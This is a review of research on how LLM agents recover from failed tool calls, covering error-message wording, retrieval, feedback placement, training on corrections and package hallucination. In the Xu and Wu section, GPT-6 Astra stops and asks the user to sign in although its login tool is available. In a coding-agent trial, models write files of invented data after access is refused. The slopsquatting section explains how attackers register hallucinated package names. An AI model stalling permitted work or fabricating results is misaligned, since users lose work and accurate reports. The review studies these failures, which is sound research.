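Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested rules that a model could hardly know in advance. A recipe service rejected requests that broke them, for example by using a flour brand not on its list of brands safe for people with coeliac disease. The model could retry up to five times, and its error messages came at one of three levels:

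- a generic error, "recipe validation failed";
- a diagnosis of each fault, such as "coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine";
- the same diagnosis with a suggested change in named fields, including the exact value to use.

Each model attempted ten tasks three times at each level, which makes 30 attempts per figure.

| Model | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
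| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Including the diagnosis in the error message helped every model. Adding the fix clearly helped the two Claude models, but for GPT-4o mini it made a difference of only four attempts in 30, which could easily be due to chance.

The results for individual tasks show when the fix mattered. Each figure below combines the three models' nine attempts:

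| Task | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a certified flour brand | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Replace coconut milk in a French recipe | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Remove baking powder from a meringue | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Multiply the quantities by 1.625 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Correct three different faults | 0 | 0 | 7 |

An error message that calls for "a specific certified brand" doesn't tell the model which brand to use, but one stating that baking powder doesn't belong in a meringue identifies what to remove. In the multiplication task, the diagnosis gave the original amounts and the ratio, so the models could calculate the answer. The fix gave the calculated amounts, but in some runs the model applied one to the wrong ingredient.

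Even the right value may not be enough if the model misapplies it. In another task, the model received a message to replace vegan cheese with nutritional yeast, but it often added the yeast and kept the cheese. Only three of nine attempts succeeded. Canedo and Chethan suggest that such messages should describe the edit, naming the item to remove and its replacement.

The fix itself is a more likely cause of the gain over the plain diagnosis than the structure of the suggestions, which the researchers credit. Only the structured message included the fix, so the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of information. Ray and Goyal kept the information the same and found that format made almost no difference to success.

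### How answers leaked into the comparison

In an early version of the recipe experiment, the message that gave only the diagnosis did about as well as the one that included the fix. Canedo and Chethan traced this to two leaks.

The first was in the diagnoses, which contained brand names, replacement ingredients and calculated amounts, so the supposedly less informative message also included the fix. Removing these details was expected to widen the gap but did not, which led to finding a leak in the task prompts. The program that ran the experiment had copied the authors' notes on what counted as success into the prompt. One note told the model to replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream, and the model saw it whichever kind of error message it later received.

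The researchers removed both leaks before collecting the results above, and wrote a program that searches prompts for known answers. The original tie still suggests that the models could use the fix equally well in ordinary prose, although the leak in the prompts makes this uncertain.

This problem could affect any comparison of error messages in which the same people write the tasks and decide which answers are correct. A leak in the prompt raises the score of every message and makes the differences between them look smaller, but a leak in only one kind of message makes that kind look better than it is.

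### Does naming the fix give away the answer?

If a message contains the right value, the model only has to copy it, so a large gain is unsurprising. Canedo and Chethan concede that the suggestions are "very close to the answer key". The problem is most obvious in their second experiment, on an invented billing service with rules about refunds and disputes. Across the three models, success was 45.6% with the generic error, 47.8% with the diagnosis and 100% with the fix. Canedo and Chethan wrote both the rules and the messages, and they treat the perfect score as evidence that the method works on another API, not as a measure of how much it would help elsewhere.

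However, an API often has access to the rules it enforces. A service that rejects a flour brand must have some way to determine which brands it accepts, and a refund service has its refund limit available. The service can include this information in the error message without having the right answer to the user's request, so this feedback is more realistic than the oracle signal in the early self-correction experiments.

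The API usually has no information about the user's intention. If a service returned the tickers `AAPL` and `APLE` for "Apple Inc.", the model would still have to use the user's request to choose between them. A suggested fix can also hide a failure. If a user asked for a refund above the limit, the service could suggest the largest refund it allows. The new call would be valid, so it would raise no error even if the user would have preferred to ask a manager for an exception.

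Some lists are also too long or too sensitive to send. VeriHarness sent at most 12 commands. A bank could not respond to an unknown account number by listing its customers' accounts.

Canedo and Chethan designed their tasks to fail validation, so the gains apply only to requests that fail validation. A better test would use an existing API written by other people, such as Stripe's API for disputed payments. Canedo and Chethan consider this the most important experiment still to run.

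### Which errors can a model repair from an ordinary message?

Programming offers more data on ordinary error messages than tool calling does. In Arimbur (2026), *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, seven models wrote Python programs for the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from a similar test, MBPP. After each failure, the model received the problem, its program and the error, then tried again, with a limit of four retries per problem.

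On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, where a program uses an undefined variable or function, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where a program runs but gives the wrong output. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, they repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

A name error identifies the undefined name, and the rest of the program usually shows what the model meant. An assertion error shows that the output is wrong, but not why. Logical mistakes may also be harder to fix whatever the message contains, so these rates do not isolate the effect of the message.

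Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave models fuller messages on 32 hard programming problems. After a wrong answer, the model received the failed test, the expected output and its own program's output, but its next attempt passed more tests in only about a third of cases. When a program was too slow, the model received an instruction to make its algorithm faster, with no advice on how, and about 20% of the next attempts passed more tests. The rate was 88% for Java programs that would not compile and 83% for Python programs that crashed, although those groups contained only 17 and 29 errors. An attempt that passed more tests did not necessarily solve the problem.

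A model can sometimes make better use of the same error message by reasoning about it. Arimbur asked some models to work out what the error meant and find its cause before rewriting the program. After two repairs, this raised the share of problems solved by Llama 3.3 70B by 12.2 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points when the model was simply asked for a correction. The first attempts differed slightly between the runs, so part of this gap may be noise.

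Error messages seem to help some models more than fresh attempts do. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval problems with up to four repairs and 90.9% with five independent attempts, which used about twice as many tokens. Llama 3.1 8B solved slightly more with independent attempts (79.9%) than with repairs (76.8%). The independent attempts were sampled more randomly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error messages.

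### Looking up the missing fact

When an error message lacks the necessary fact, the application can search for it in documentation. Tsay, Wright and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Repairing Tool Calls Using Post-tool Execution Reflection and RAG* with `kubectl`, a command-line tool for managing Kubernetes, which runs applications across many computers. For each of 772 failed commands that a model had written, their system used the user's request, the command and the error to search 101 manual pages and 186 troubleshooting discussions. A model then rewrote the command using the passages from the search. For comparison, the same model also rewrote the command without them.

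The documents did not reliably help. With them, more of the rewritten commands ran for six of the 11 models, and fewer ran for five. The average share that ran fell slightly, from 43.4% to 41.2%. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose by 13 points, while Mistral Large's fell by 30.

The kind of document mattered when the researchers tested each source separately on five models. On average, 47% of the rewritten commands ran when the models had no documents, 43% when they had the manual pages, 53% when they had the troubleshooting discussions and 52% when they had both. This may be because a troubleshooting discussion often starts from an error and ends with a fix, whereas a manual page describes everything a command can do.

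For 25 of the errors and seven models, the researchers also checked by hand whether the new command did what the user asked. The share of correct answers rose from 29% to 36% when the models had the documents. Almost half of the improvement came from Llama 3.1 8B, which went from one correct answer to seven.

In one case, GPT-4o invented a resource called `alerts` and wrote `kubectl get alerts`. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to repair this without documentation, it wrote a command that ran but did not do what was asked. With the manual page for `kubectl get events`, it produced the right command. GPT-4o could correct its own mistake with or without the page, so it had probably learned the command in training.

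Retrieval can also introduce mistakes. With it, DeepSeek-V3's share of working commands fell by 20 points, and the model tended to invent arguments. When asked to create a service called `catalog-service-clusterip`, it wrote a command for `hello-node-64c578bdf8-jp7dt`. The search in *AutoFeedback* was easier because the route-planning service's documentation gives one definite explanation for code 20000.

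### When a raw error is enough

In LAST-CQ, raw database errors worked about as well as hints based on the schema, probably because the hints mostly repeated the schema, which the model already had. *CypherGuard*, by contrast, gave the model a country's name as it was stored in the database, which the schema did not contain.

The same distinction fits most of the results in *FeedbackEval* (2025), in which five models each had one attempt to repair 572 faulty Python programs:

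| Message | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Review by a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |
| Warnings from a program that analyses code | 49.2% |
| Only that the code was wrong | 53.1% |
| Failed tests, with the expected outputs | 57.9% |
| Review by a model that had seen the solution | 62.9% |

The two least effective messages, from a code analyser and from a reviewer without the solution, contained more detail than the bare "wrong". The analyser also reports matters such as style, which may have nothing to do with the fault, and the reviewer has to guess what the fault is. In one example, such a reviewer's suggestions led the model to add error handling and leave the fault in place. The most effective message drew on the correct program, which makes it an oracle signal.

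*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* repeated part of this experiment and again found that test results were the most helpful feedback for Python programs. They had no such advantage for Java programs. The researchers suggest that this was because some faults in the Java programs were clear from the code alone, and because the testing tool reported little more than that a check had failed.

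*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports that when the fault was in the model's own tool call, no wording of the error message changed recovery by more than four points. It also reports that recovering from a missing permission required a message that named the fix.

### The same words in a different place

A model may have all the necessary facts and still not act on them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) kept the error text the same and changed how models received it. Some errors were temporary, so the right response was to repeat the call. When the error appeared in the tool's result, as it normally does, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and put the same error in a note after the user's request, those five models almost always responded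 correctly.

Adding one sentence of advice to the tool's result also helped five of the six models. For temporary errors, the advice was that the same call would probably work on a second try. More detailed messages may therefore have helped in other experiments partly because they told the model what to do next. Advice to retry is safe only if the call can run twice without harm.

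## How does the benefit depend on the model that reads the message?

Stronger models need less help with mistakes that are visible in their calls. The newest ones repair most bad arguments even when the only message is "Operation failed." When the cause lies outside the call, as with an expired login, the wording of the error message matters far more. In the main experiment on this, the largest model followed the advice in error messages so literally that one bad suggestion almost always stopped it. Small models tend to repeat the failed call, though training on failures and corrections helps them recover.

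### Advice meant for a developer

Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around services built for human developers, and they pass on error messages written for those developers. A developer can follow the instruction "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" by opening a terminal and logging in, but a model that can only call the server's tools has no terminal to run the command in.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu examined 3,001 error messages in the source code of 150 popular servers. Nearly all gave the cause of the failure, and 949 also included a next step. Half of those steps were right only for some callers, because they depended on something the server couldn't observe, such as the caller's login or tools.

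Login errors were the worst case. Of the 67 next steps for these errors, 62 were a terminal command, a change to a configuration file or a visit to a web page. In 12 of those 62 cases, the server had a tool that could have made the repair. For rate limits, which cap how many requests a caller may make, 20 of the 30 steps were to wait and try again, and none specified which call to repeat. OpenAI's Codex agents sorted the messages using written rules, so the counts may contain some mistakes.

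### Six messages for the same failure

Xu and Wu then tested what models do with such advice. They replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard up to a chosen call, made that call fail and gave the model one of six messages. The model could make up to eight more tool calls. It had recovered only if every service ended the turn in the correct state. When a login had expired, for example, the messages were:

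| Message | Text |
|---|---|
| Generic | "Operation failed." |
| Cause | "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." |
| Cause and correct step | "Please re-authorize to continue." |
| Cause and correct step, naming the tool | "Call ticket_login first." |
| Cause and a wrong step that the model can take | "Call close_ticket first." |
| Cause and a step that the model can't take | "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" |

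There were 168 failures, 24 of each of seven kinds. Five OpenAI models met every failure three times with each message, which makes 15,120 trials. In four of the seven kinds, the fault lay in the model's own call. The models recovered in this share of trials, on average:

| Message | Bad unit or format | Field left out | Wrong tool | No such record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83% | 86% | 80% | 98% |
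| Cause | 79% | 88% | 81% | 98% |
| Correct step, first wording | 82% | 88% | 82% | 97% |
| Correct step, second wording | 82% | 88% | 81% | 97% |
| Wrong step, possible | 81% | 87% | 81% | 99% |
| Step not possible | 81% | 86% | 81% | 98% |

Results with every message were within four points of those with "Operation failed." The models could compare their call with the schema and the request, so the message added little, and even wrong advice did almost no harm.

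In the other three kinds, the call itself was sound, and the model could learn what was wrong only from the message:

| Message | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Correct step, first wording | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Correct step, second wording | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Wrong step, possible | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| Step not possible | 45% | 0% | 8% |

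When the login had expired, stating the cause raised recovery from 61% to 82%, but adding the terminal command to that statement lowered recovery to 45%. The models had logged in earlier in the conversation and still had the login tool and password, so the repair took two calls.

### The largest model lost the most

The harm from the terminal command varied greatly between models:

| Model | Cause only | Terminal command added | Login tool named instead | Command deleted |
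|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% | 75% |

Among the GPT-6 models, the loss grew with size, from 26 points for Luna, the smallest, to 39 for Sol and 69 for Astra, the largest. Astra failed in 68 of its 72 trials with the command. In 48 of those failures, it left the repair to the user in its last message, for example by asking the user to sign in, although the login tool was on its list.

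Given only the cause, Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at recovering, so the difference lies in how each model treated the instruction. GPT-5.5 often ignored the command and logged in. Xu and Wu call Astra's behaviour literal compliance, meaning that the model treats the suggested step as the repair and gives up when it can't carry that step out. They cite OpenAI guidance that describes Astra as more tentative than earlier models and more likely to return to the user before finishing the work.

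Some users might prefer a model that asks before it logs in again, but the test counts asking as a failure. The command also came from a Reddit server, while the failing tools belonged to other services, so a matching command might have had a different effect. All five models came from one company. None had a terminal, whereas a coding agent with one could run a suitable command.

### When a retry is the right answer

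In the rate-limit trials, the message "Operation failed." led to recovery 59% of the time, while a message giving the true cause led to recovery only 5% of the time. The simulated limit cleared at once, so any model that repeated the call succeeded. A model may well try again when the message gives no cause, but has good reason to stop when the message reports a rate limit. A real service might have rejected the second call too.

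The models recovered in 6% of trials when the message was "Wait before retrying.", the wording that GitHub's server uses. They had no clock and no means of waiting, and most ended their turn. When the message was to wait a few seconds and call a named tool again, recovery rose to 88%, and the average number of tool calls per trial rose from 0.37 to 1.42. The improvement seems to come from the instruction to call again, since the models also recovered in 66% of trials when the message named the wrong tool.

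The results for missing permissions need similar caution. In the experiment, logging in again restored the permission, so a model that stopped failed the task. Outside the experiment, many permission refusals are final, and a model is then right to stop and tell the user.

The experiment points to two remedies. A server's developer can name one of the server's own tools in the next step, because every caller can use those. Naming the login tool instead of the terminal command raised average recovery from 45% to 84%. An agent's developer, who usually can't edit other people's servers, can delete the advice before the model reads it. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna do this with a short prompt, and recovery rose to 82%. Where the deleted advice had been correct, recovery fell by less than two points, within the margin of error.

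Running the prompt that deletes advice on all 949 survey messages with a next step cost nine cents. The step could be separated from the cause in 764 of those messages. The prompt removed it from 752, but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548. Deleting the step also works poorly for rate limits and missing permissions, where giving the cause alone led to almost no recoveries.

### Moving the same advice around

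The previous section described how Woo and colleagues improved recovery by moving an error from the tool's result to a note. Their full study of 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, shows that the best place for the note depends on the model.

Each note described the failed call, quoted the error and added one sentence of guidance. For a temporary failure, the guidance was to repeat the call. For a correctable one, it was to change the value named in the error. For a failure that the model couldn't fix, it was to stop and inform the user. At first, the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the note in the user's earlier message. This worked well for retries and corrections, but the Llama models then kept calling tools when they should have stopped:

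| Form of the message | Failed call kept? | Llama 3.3 70B stops when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Error left in the tool's result | Yes | 95% |
| Note added to the user's earlier message | No | 2% |
| Note in a new message after the failure | Yes | 100% |

Stronger wording didn't help. Llama 3.1 8B didn't stop in any of the 60 cases, even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." Putting the note in a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. The new message seems to matter more than the record of the failed call, since deleting the call but keeping the new message lowered accuracy by only two to four points.

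Most other models showed no such difference. Without the two Llama models with the stopping failure, the two kinds of message were within 0.2 points of each other on average, and Qwen2.5 7B did 2.8 points worse with the new message. Llama 3.3 70B had the same weakness as the much smaller Llama model, so model family mattered more than size here.

Woo and colleagues also built the new-message form into software that runs language models. This software must recognise errors and choose the guidance by itself. On ToolMaze, the test of recovery from tool failures, the software raised the pass rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3 8B, for example, passed 43% of runs with temporary faults, up from 3%. For permanent faults, a model passes by stopping rather than by completing the task.

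The software produced these gains even though it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. A second system, which was given the type of every fault in advance, scored another 16.8 points higher with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones. The test supplied these types as an oracle signal, but real tools often have information about why they failed and could return it.

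On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks with both visible failures and silently corrupted data, the software made no measurable difference. The score depends on the final state after many steps, whereas a note affects only one decision. The software also gives no guidance about missing tools, one of the faults in that test.

The result was clearer in a small trial with a coding agent, which had to fetch data from a service and write it to a file, but the service refused access. With the notes, two Qwen3 models reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the notes, the models reported it in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented data in the other 5. Results were mixed when the errors were temporary. With the notes, Qwen3 32B passed all six runs instead of three, but Qwen3 8B passed two instead of three.

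In the experiments that compared positions for the note, the guidance always stated the right kind of action, so a higher score shows that a model follows advice better in that position, not that it diagnoses failures better.

### Why small models repeat a failed call

Very small models have trouble with a record of a failed call even when it comes without advice. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models and found that recording a failed call and its error made all of them more likely to write the same call again. Woo and colleagues report that the probability of repeating the call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 for models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

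Most of this came from having the call in the conversation, regardless of the result attached to it. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, and the failed call is one such pattern. With tool calls, the error message made the models slightly more likely to repeat the call, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and the bad argument. With faulty Python programs, the error message made them slightly less likely to repeat the original program, so these models can make some use of an error.

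Deleting the failed call doesn't solve the problem, because the conversation then contains no evidence against the model's first choice. Woo and colleagues report that the model repeated the failed call most often when it retried from a clean conversation. A description of the failure written by the surrounding software removed 76% of the effect.

Somewhat larger models still recover much less often than the best ones. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 8B went on to succeed after about 20% of its errors on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so after more than half.

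### Training on a model's own mistakes

Developers can also train a model to use error messages. Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025), in *ToolReflection*, made the training examples in three steps:

1. They collected requests that need a tool.
2. They ran a model on these requests and kept the calls that produced an error from the Python interpreter or the web service.
3. They joined each wrong call to its error message and the correct call, with a short piece of reasoning in between.

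Further training on these examples teaches the model to follow an error with a correction. In one case, a unit-conversion tool rejected "Pascal", and the trained model used the error message to find the accepted form, `Pa`.

The clearest test used 89 requests for five real tools that the model, Vicuna 13B, had not been trained on. The prompts included no examples of how to call the tools, and the model had three attempts.

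| Training data | Right on the first attempt | Right after up to three |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool examples | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| With examples of 141 invented tools | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| With error corrections as well | 44.9% | 62.9% |

Extra attempts raised the model's score by 18 points after it had seen corrections, but not before. The paper's headline gain of 56.2 points is the difference between the first and last rows. More than half of that gain comes from the greater variety of tools in the training data, and 22.5 points come from corrections. In an easier version, where the prompt included an example call, corrections added nothing to the final score.

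Gains on other tests were smaller. Accuracy on ToolAlpaca's real services rose from 35.1% to 45.6%, and success on 100 tasks with several dependent steps rose from 13% to 17%. The trained model also remained poor at correcting wrong values. When a user asked for the coordinates of Rue de l'Église in Paris, the model left out the city, and the service returned a street of that name in Boësses, with no error for the model to learn from.

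### Tool-MVR and the quality of the examples

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, trained a system called Tool-MVR with a similar method. They started from 11,765 checked solutions to tool-use tasks and had a model try its own calls at random steps. When a call failed, GPT-4 wrote a reflection that explained the fault and planned a fix, and the next call in the checked solution served as the correction. This produced 3,625 examples, each containing an error, a reflection and a correction. *ReGRPO* (2026) builds examples in the same form for models that also read images, with GPT-4o as the teacher.

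The researchers tested the result on 910 cases with planted errors. All but the last row below are versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Model | Errors recognised | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Trained on ToolBench, an older dataset | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on the checked solutions | 60.3% | 50.4% |
| Trained on the reflections as well (Tool-MVR) | 67.5% | 58.9% |
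| GPT-4 | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Ma and colleagues stress the contrast between correction rates of 9.1% and 58.9%, but the reflection examples account for only 8.5 points of the difference. Training on ToolBench had made the model much worse than it originally was. Ma and colleagues attribute this decline to training only on successful examples, but the checked solutions also contain no reflections, and they raised the correction rate to 50.4%.

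Bad data is a more likely cause. Ma and colleagues counted about three-quarters of the solutions in ToolBench as faulty. Polyakov and colleagues say that some of the solutions show a model repeatedly meeting the same error without fixing it. A model trained on such examples may have learned to do the same.

Recognising the error was the main obstacle for every model in the table. Assuming the models corrected only errors they had recognised, Tool-MVR fixed 87% of the errors it recognised and GPT-4 fixed 94%. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the reflection examples raised the pass rate from 76.2% to 83.8% with Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 78.8% to 80.5% with Llama 3.1 8B.

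### Practising recovery with reinforcement learning

A fixed set of corrections goes out of date as the model improves, because the model stops making the mistakes in the set and makes others. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model try each task several times and making the better attempts more likely. But if every attempt at a task fails equally badly, the model has no better attempt to learn from.

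Fission-GRPO, the method of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, turns such failures into new exercises:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a task, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates it.
2. A program picks out the failed attempts. If the format was wrong, a fixed rule supplies the error message. If the call was well formed but wrong, a second model writes the message, with the correct call in view.
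3. The model starts again from its own failed call and the message, makes a new group of attempts, and learns from the ones that recover best.

The table gives accuracy on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 7.8% | 19.4% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| With recovery practice, same message for every error | 17.8% | 37.3% | 44.0% |
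| With recovery practice, specific messages | 20.4% | 40.9% | 46.8% |

Practice with a generic message improved results by about one point, which could be noise, while specific messages improved them by about three to four. The share of errors that the 8B model recovered from rose by 5.7 points, while its rate of success without any error rose by only 1.75 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning still did worse when given the same number of training updates (41.8% against 46.8%).

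The second model could see the correct call, so its messages were an oracle signal, though only in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instructed it not to reveal the answer, and human annotators judged that 96% of a sample of messages complied. But one of the paper's examples of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", contains the right value. The trained model may therefore have practised copying values more than working them out. In the tests, the trained model had only the benchmark's own messages, and it still improved.

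Real services also fail for reasons unrelated to the call. To prepare a model for this, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, logged 177,700 tool results and found 24,510 errors among them. They inserted errors of the same kinds at random into 557 simulated services. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same task to extract rules for recovery, then used these rules to produce good continuations after a mistake. They removed the rules from the training examples so that Qwen3 8B had to learn to recover without them. The trained model beat others of its size on a set of five tool-use tests, but the method combines so many parts that this result doesn't isolate the effect of the errors.

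Learning to recover differs from learning to avoid mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B in identical situations before and after reinforcement learning, using a grid game and programming tasks. The trained version chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases just after a planted mistake, but in fewer than half across ordinary situations. Starting from the same mistakes, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

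This advantage shrank when the model had only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed. A model trained this way may therefore be no safer for payments or deletions, where the first call has to be right. Larger models may also gain less from such training. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), who trained models to reflect on failed calls in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, expect models above about 70 billion parameters to have less room for improvement.

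### How often models recover alone

Many models fix a good share of their errors without outside help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded attempts at web and desktop tasks, mostly by models that worked with a mouse and keyboard. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The models attempting the tasks recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, typically within two or three steps.

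Attempts in which the model recovered from every error ended in success far more often than the others:

| Errors recovered in the attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Duan and colleagues observed the attempts without intervening, so their results don't establish that recovery caused the success. Easy tasks are easier to complete, and their errors are probably easier to fix. The middle group can contain only attempts with at least two errors, so its tasks were probably harder. Recovery and success are also linked partly by definition, because an unfixed error that blocks the task guarantees failure. A fifth of the attempts with no recovery still succeeded, so some of the errors didn't matter. To measure the effect of recovery, an experimenter would have to fix errors in a random half of the attempts and compare the outcomes.

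The same problem affects another of the study's findings. After recovering from one error, models recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The models may have learned from the first recovery, as Duan and colleagues suggest, or some types of error may be easy to recover from every time.

If a model will recover anyway, an extra message interrupts it needlessly. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict which errors a model would fix on its own, and it was right for 74% to 77% of them. A language model asked to make the same prediction was right for 67% to 76%. The researchers did not test whether acting on the predictions would lead to more completed tasks.

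### What a more capable model needs

On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. *AutoFeedback* reported a similar gap in 2024. Its two loops together fixed all of GPT-4 Turbo's failures but only about 62% of Llama 2's.

A more capable model therefore needs less help with visible mistakes, but it depends on the message as much as a weak model does for facts that exist only in the service. It may also follow the message more closely. A single added sentence took GPT-6 Astra from 75% to 6%. The evidence that stronger models follow messages more closely comes mainly from one company's models, and differences in training may explain it as well as capability does. Even so, a developer who moves to a newer model has reason to check the instructions in old error messages, since advice that the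 previous model ignored may stop the new one.

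## Does the feedback reduce hallucination, or only the kind a checker can see?

Feedback mostly reduces the hallucinations that its check can detect. Checking names against a list of real ones catches most invented names. That check can miss invented values, unsuitable tools and false reports of what a tool returned. Detecting these takes other evidence, such as the user's request, a live record or the log of calls. When the model lacks a fact that only the user has, a second call can't be right either, and the model should ask for the fact or stop.

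### An order number that fits the pattern

Suppose a shop's tool `get_order` requires an order number made of `ORD-` and six digits. A customer asks where last week's order is but gives no number, and the model fills in `ORD-482913`. The schema accepts it. What happens next depends on whose number it is:

| The number belongs to | Schema check | Lookup among all orders | Lookup among the customer's own orders | Comparison with the request |
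|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Another customer | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The same customer, but a different order | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the second row, the call passes both the schema check and an ordinary lookup. The tool returns a real delivery date for a stranger's parcel, so the model receives no error to correct. Only the last check works in every row, because the customer never gave the number.

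Retrying can make this worse. If the shop has used 300,000 of the million possible numbers, a random guess has a 30% chance of matching a real order. If the model guesses again after each "not found", the chance of a match within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The loop would then usually end in a successful call that returns the wrong order.

The same reasoning divides tool hallucinations by what could expose them:

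| Hallucination | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Invented name | A list of what exists |
| Invented value of the right type | The request or a live record |
| Real but unsuitable tool | The user's intent |
| Invented account of what a tool returned | The log of the call |

### Invented names

*Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Mali, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, tested a validator that compared generated code with an index of real names. The benchmark had 7,784 programming tasks covering 1,946 APIs from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Some versions of the system also added a compact description of the API to the prompt, either for every task or only when a trained routing model predicted that it would help.

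| Method | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No description or repair | 84.8% |
| Repair guided by the validator | 96.6% |
| Description when the routing model called for it | 97.97% |
| Description for every task | 98.4% |
| Routing and repair together | 98.63% |

Repair alone removed about 78% of the failures. Routing and repair together cost only 1.16 times as much as the baseline, while describing the API for every task cost far more. However, most of the failures were invalid or missing parameters, which a validator can detect, and a validator also decided which tasks passed. The scores therefore measure how well the code matched the schemas, and code that sent a valid request about the wrong customer would probably have passed.

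Software packages that models invent allow a comparison with self-review. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it, an attack called slopsquatting.

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small open models to recommend packages in four programming languages:

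| Method | Invented share of recommended packages |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 29.7% |
| Up to five rounds of self-review | 25.6% |
| Always choosing the most probable next token, without review | 25.6% |
| Registry entries added to the prompt | 18.1% |

On average, self-review did no better than making the model's word choice less random. It cut the hallucination rate by at least half for Llama 3.1 8B in three of the languages, but doubled it, from 12.6% to 26.4%, for one DeepSeek model writing Python. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that self-review often fails when a model is confident in an invented package. Registry entries lowered the rate in Python, Ruby and Rust but raised it by an average of 12.7 percentage points in JavaScript, possibly because the search returned unsuitable entries.

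An incomplete list can also make real names look invented. Python includes modules such as `os` and `math`, which don't appear on PyPI. When Djire and colleagues left these out of the list, the measured rate for ordinary Python generation rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. So nearly a quarter of the names flagged using the shorter list were real.

Newer models still invent packages, though fewer than before. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, checked 199,840 responses from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, and the five models had 104 invented names in common. Within six months, someone had registered about 1% of the invented names, so a simple existence check would then accept them.

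Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore added a second check that looks at a package's maintainers and other details. Of the 179 names the two checks flagged, about half already existed on PyPI. That share probably overstates the danger, because 36 of the flags were for `pil`, the name correct programs use to import the real package Pillow. Installing `pil`, however, would fetch something other than Pillow.

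Retrying helped only a minority of the flagged programs. Llama 3.1 8B produced a clean program on the retry in 28 of 114 cases, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B then produced one for 14 of the 85 failures passed to it. Over a third of the prompts were designed to encourage invention, so ordinary requests would probably cause fewer failures.

Language models can also invent parameters for Python functions. According to *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), linters, which check code for common faults, can miss these parameters, which then cause a failure only when the program runs.

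### Invented values

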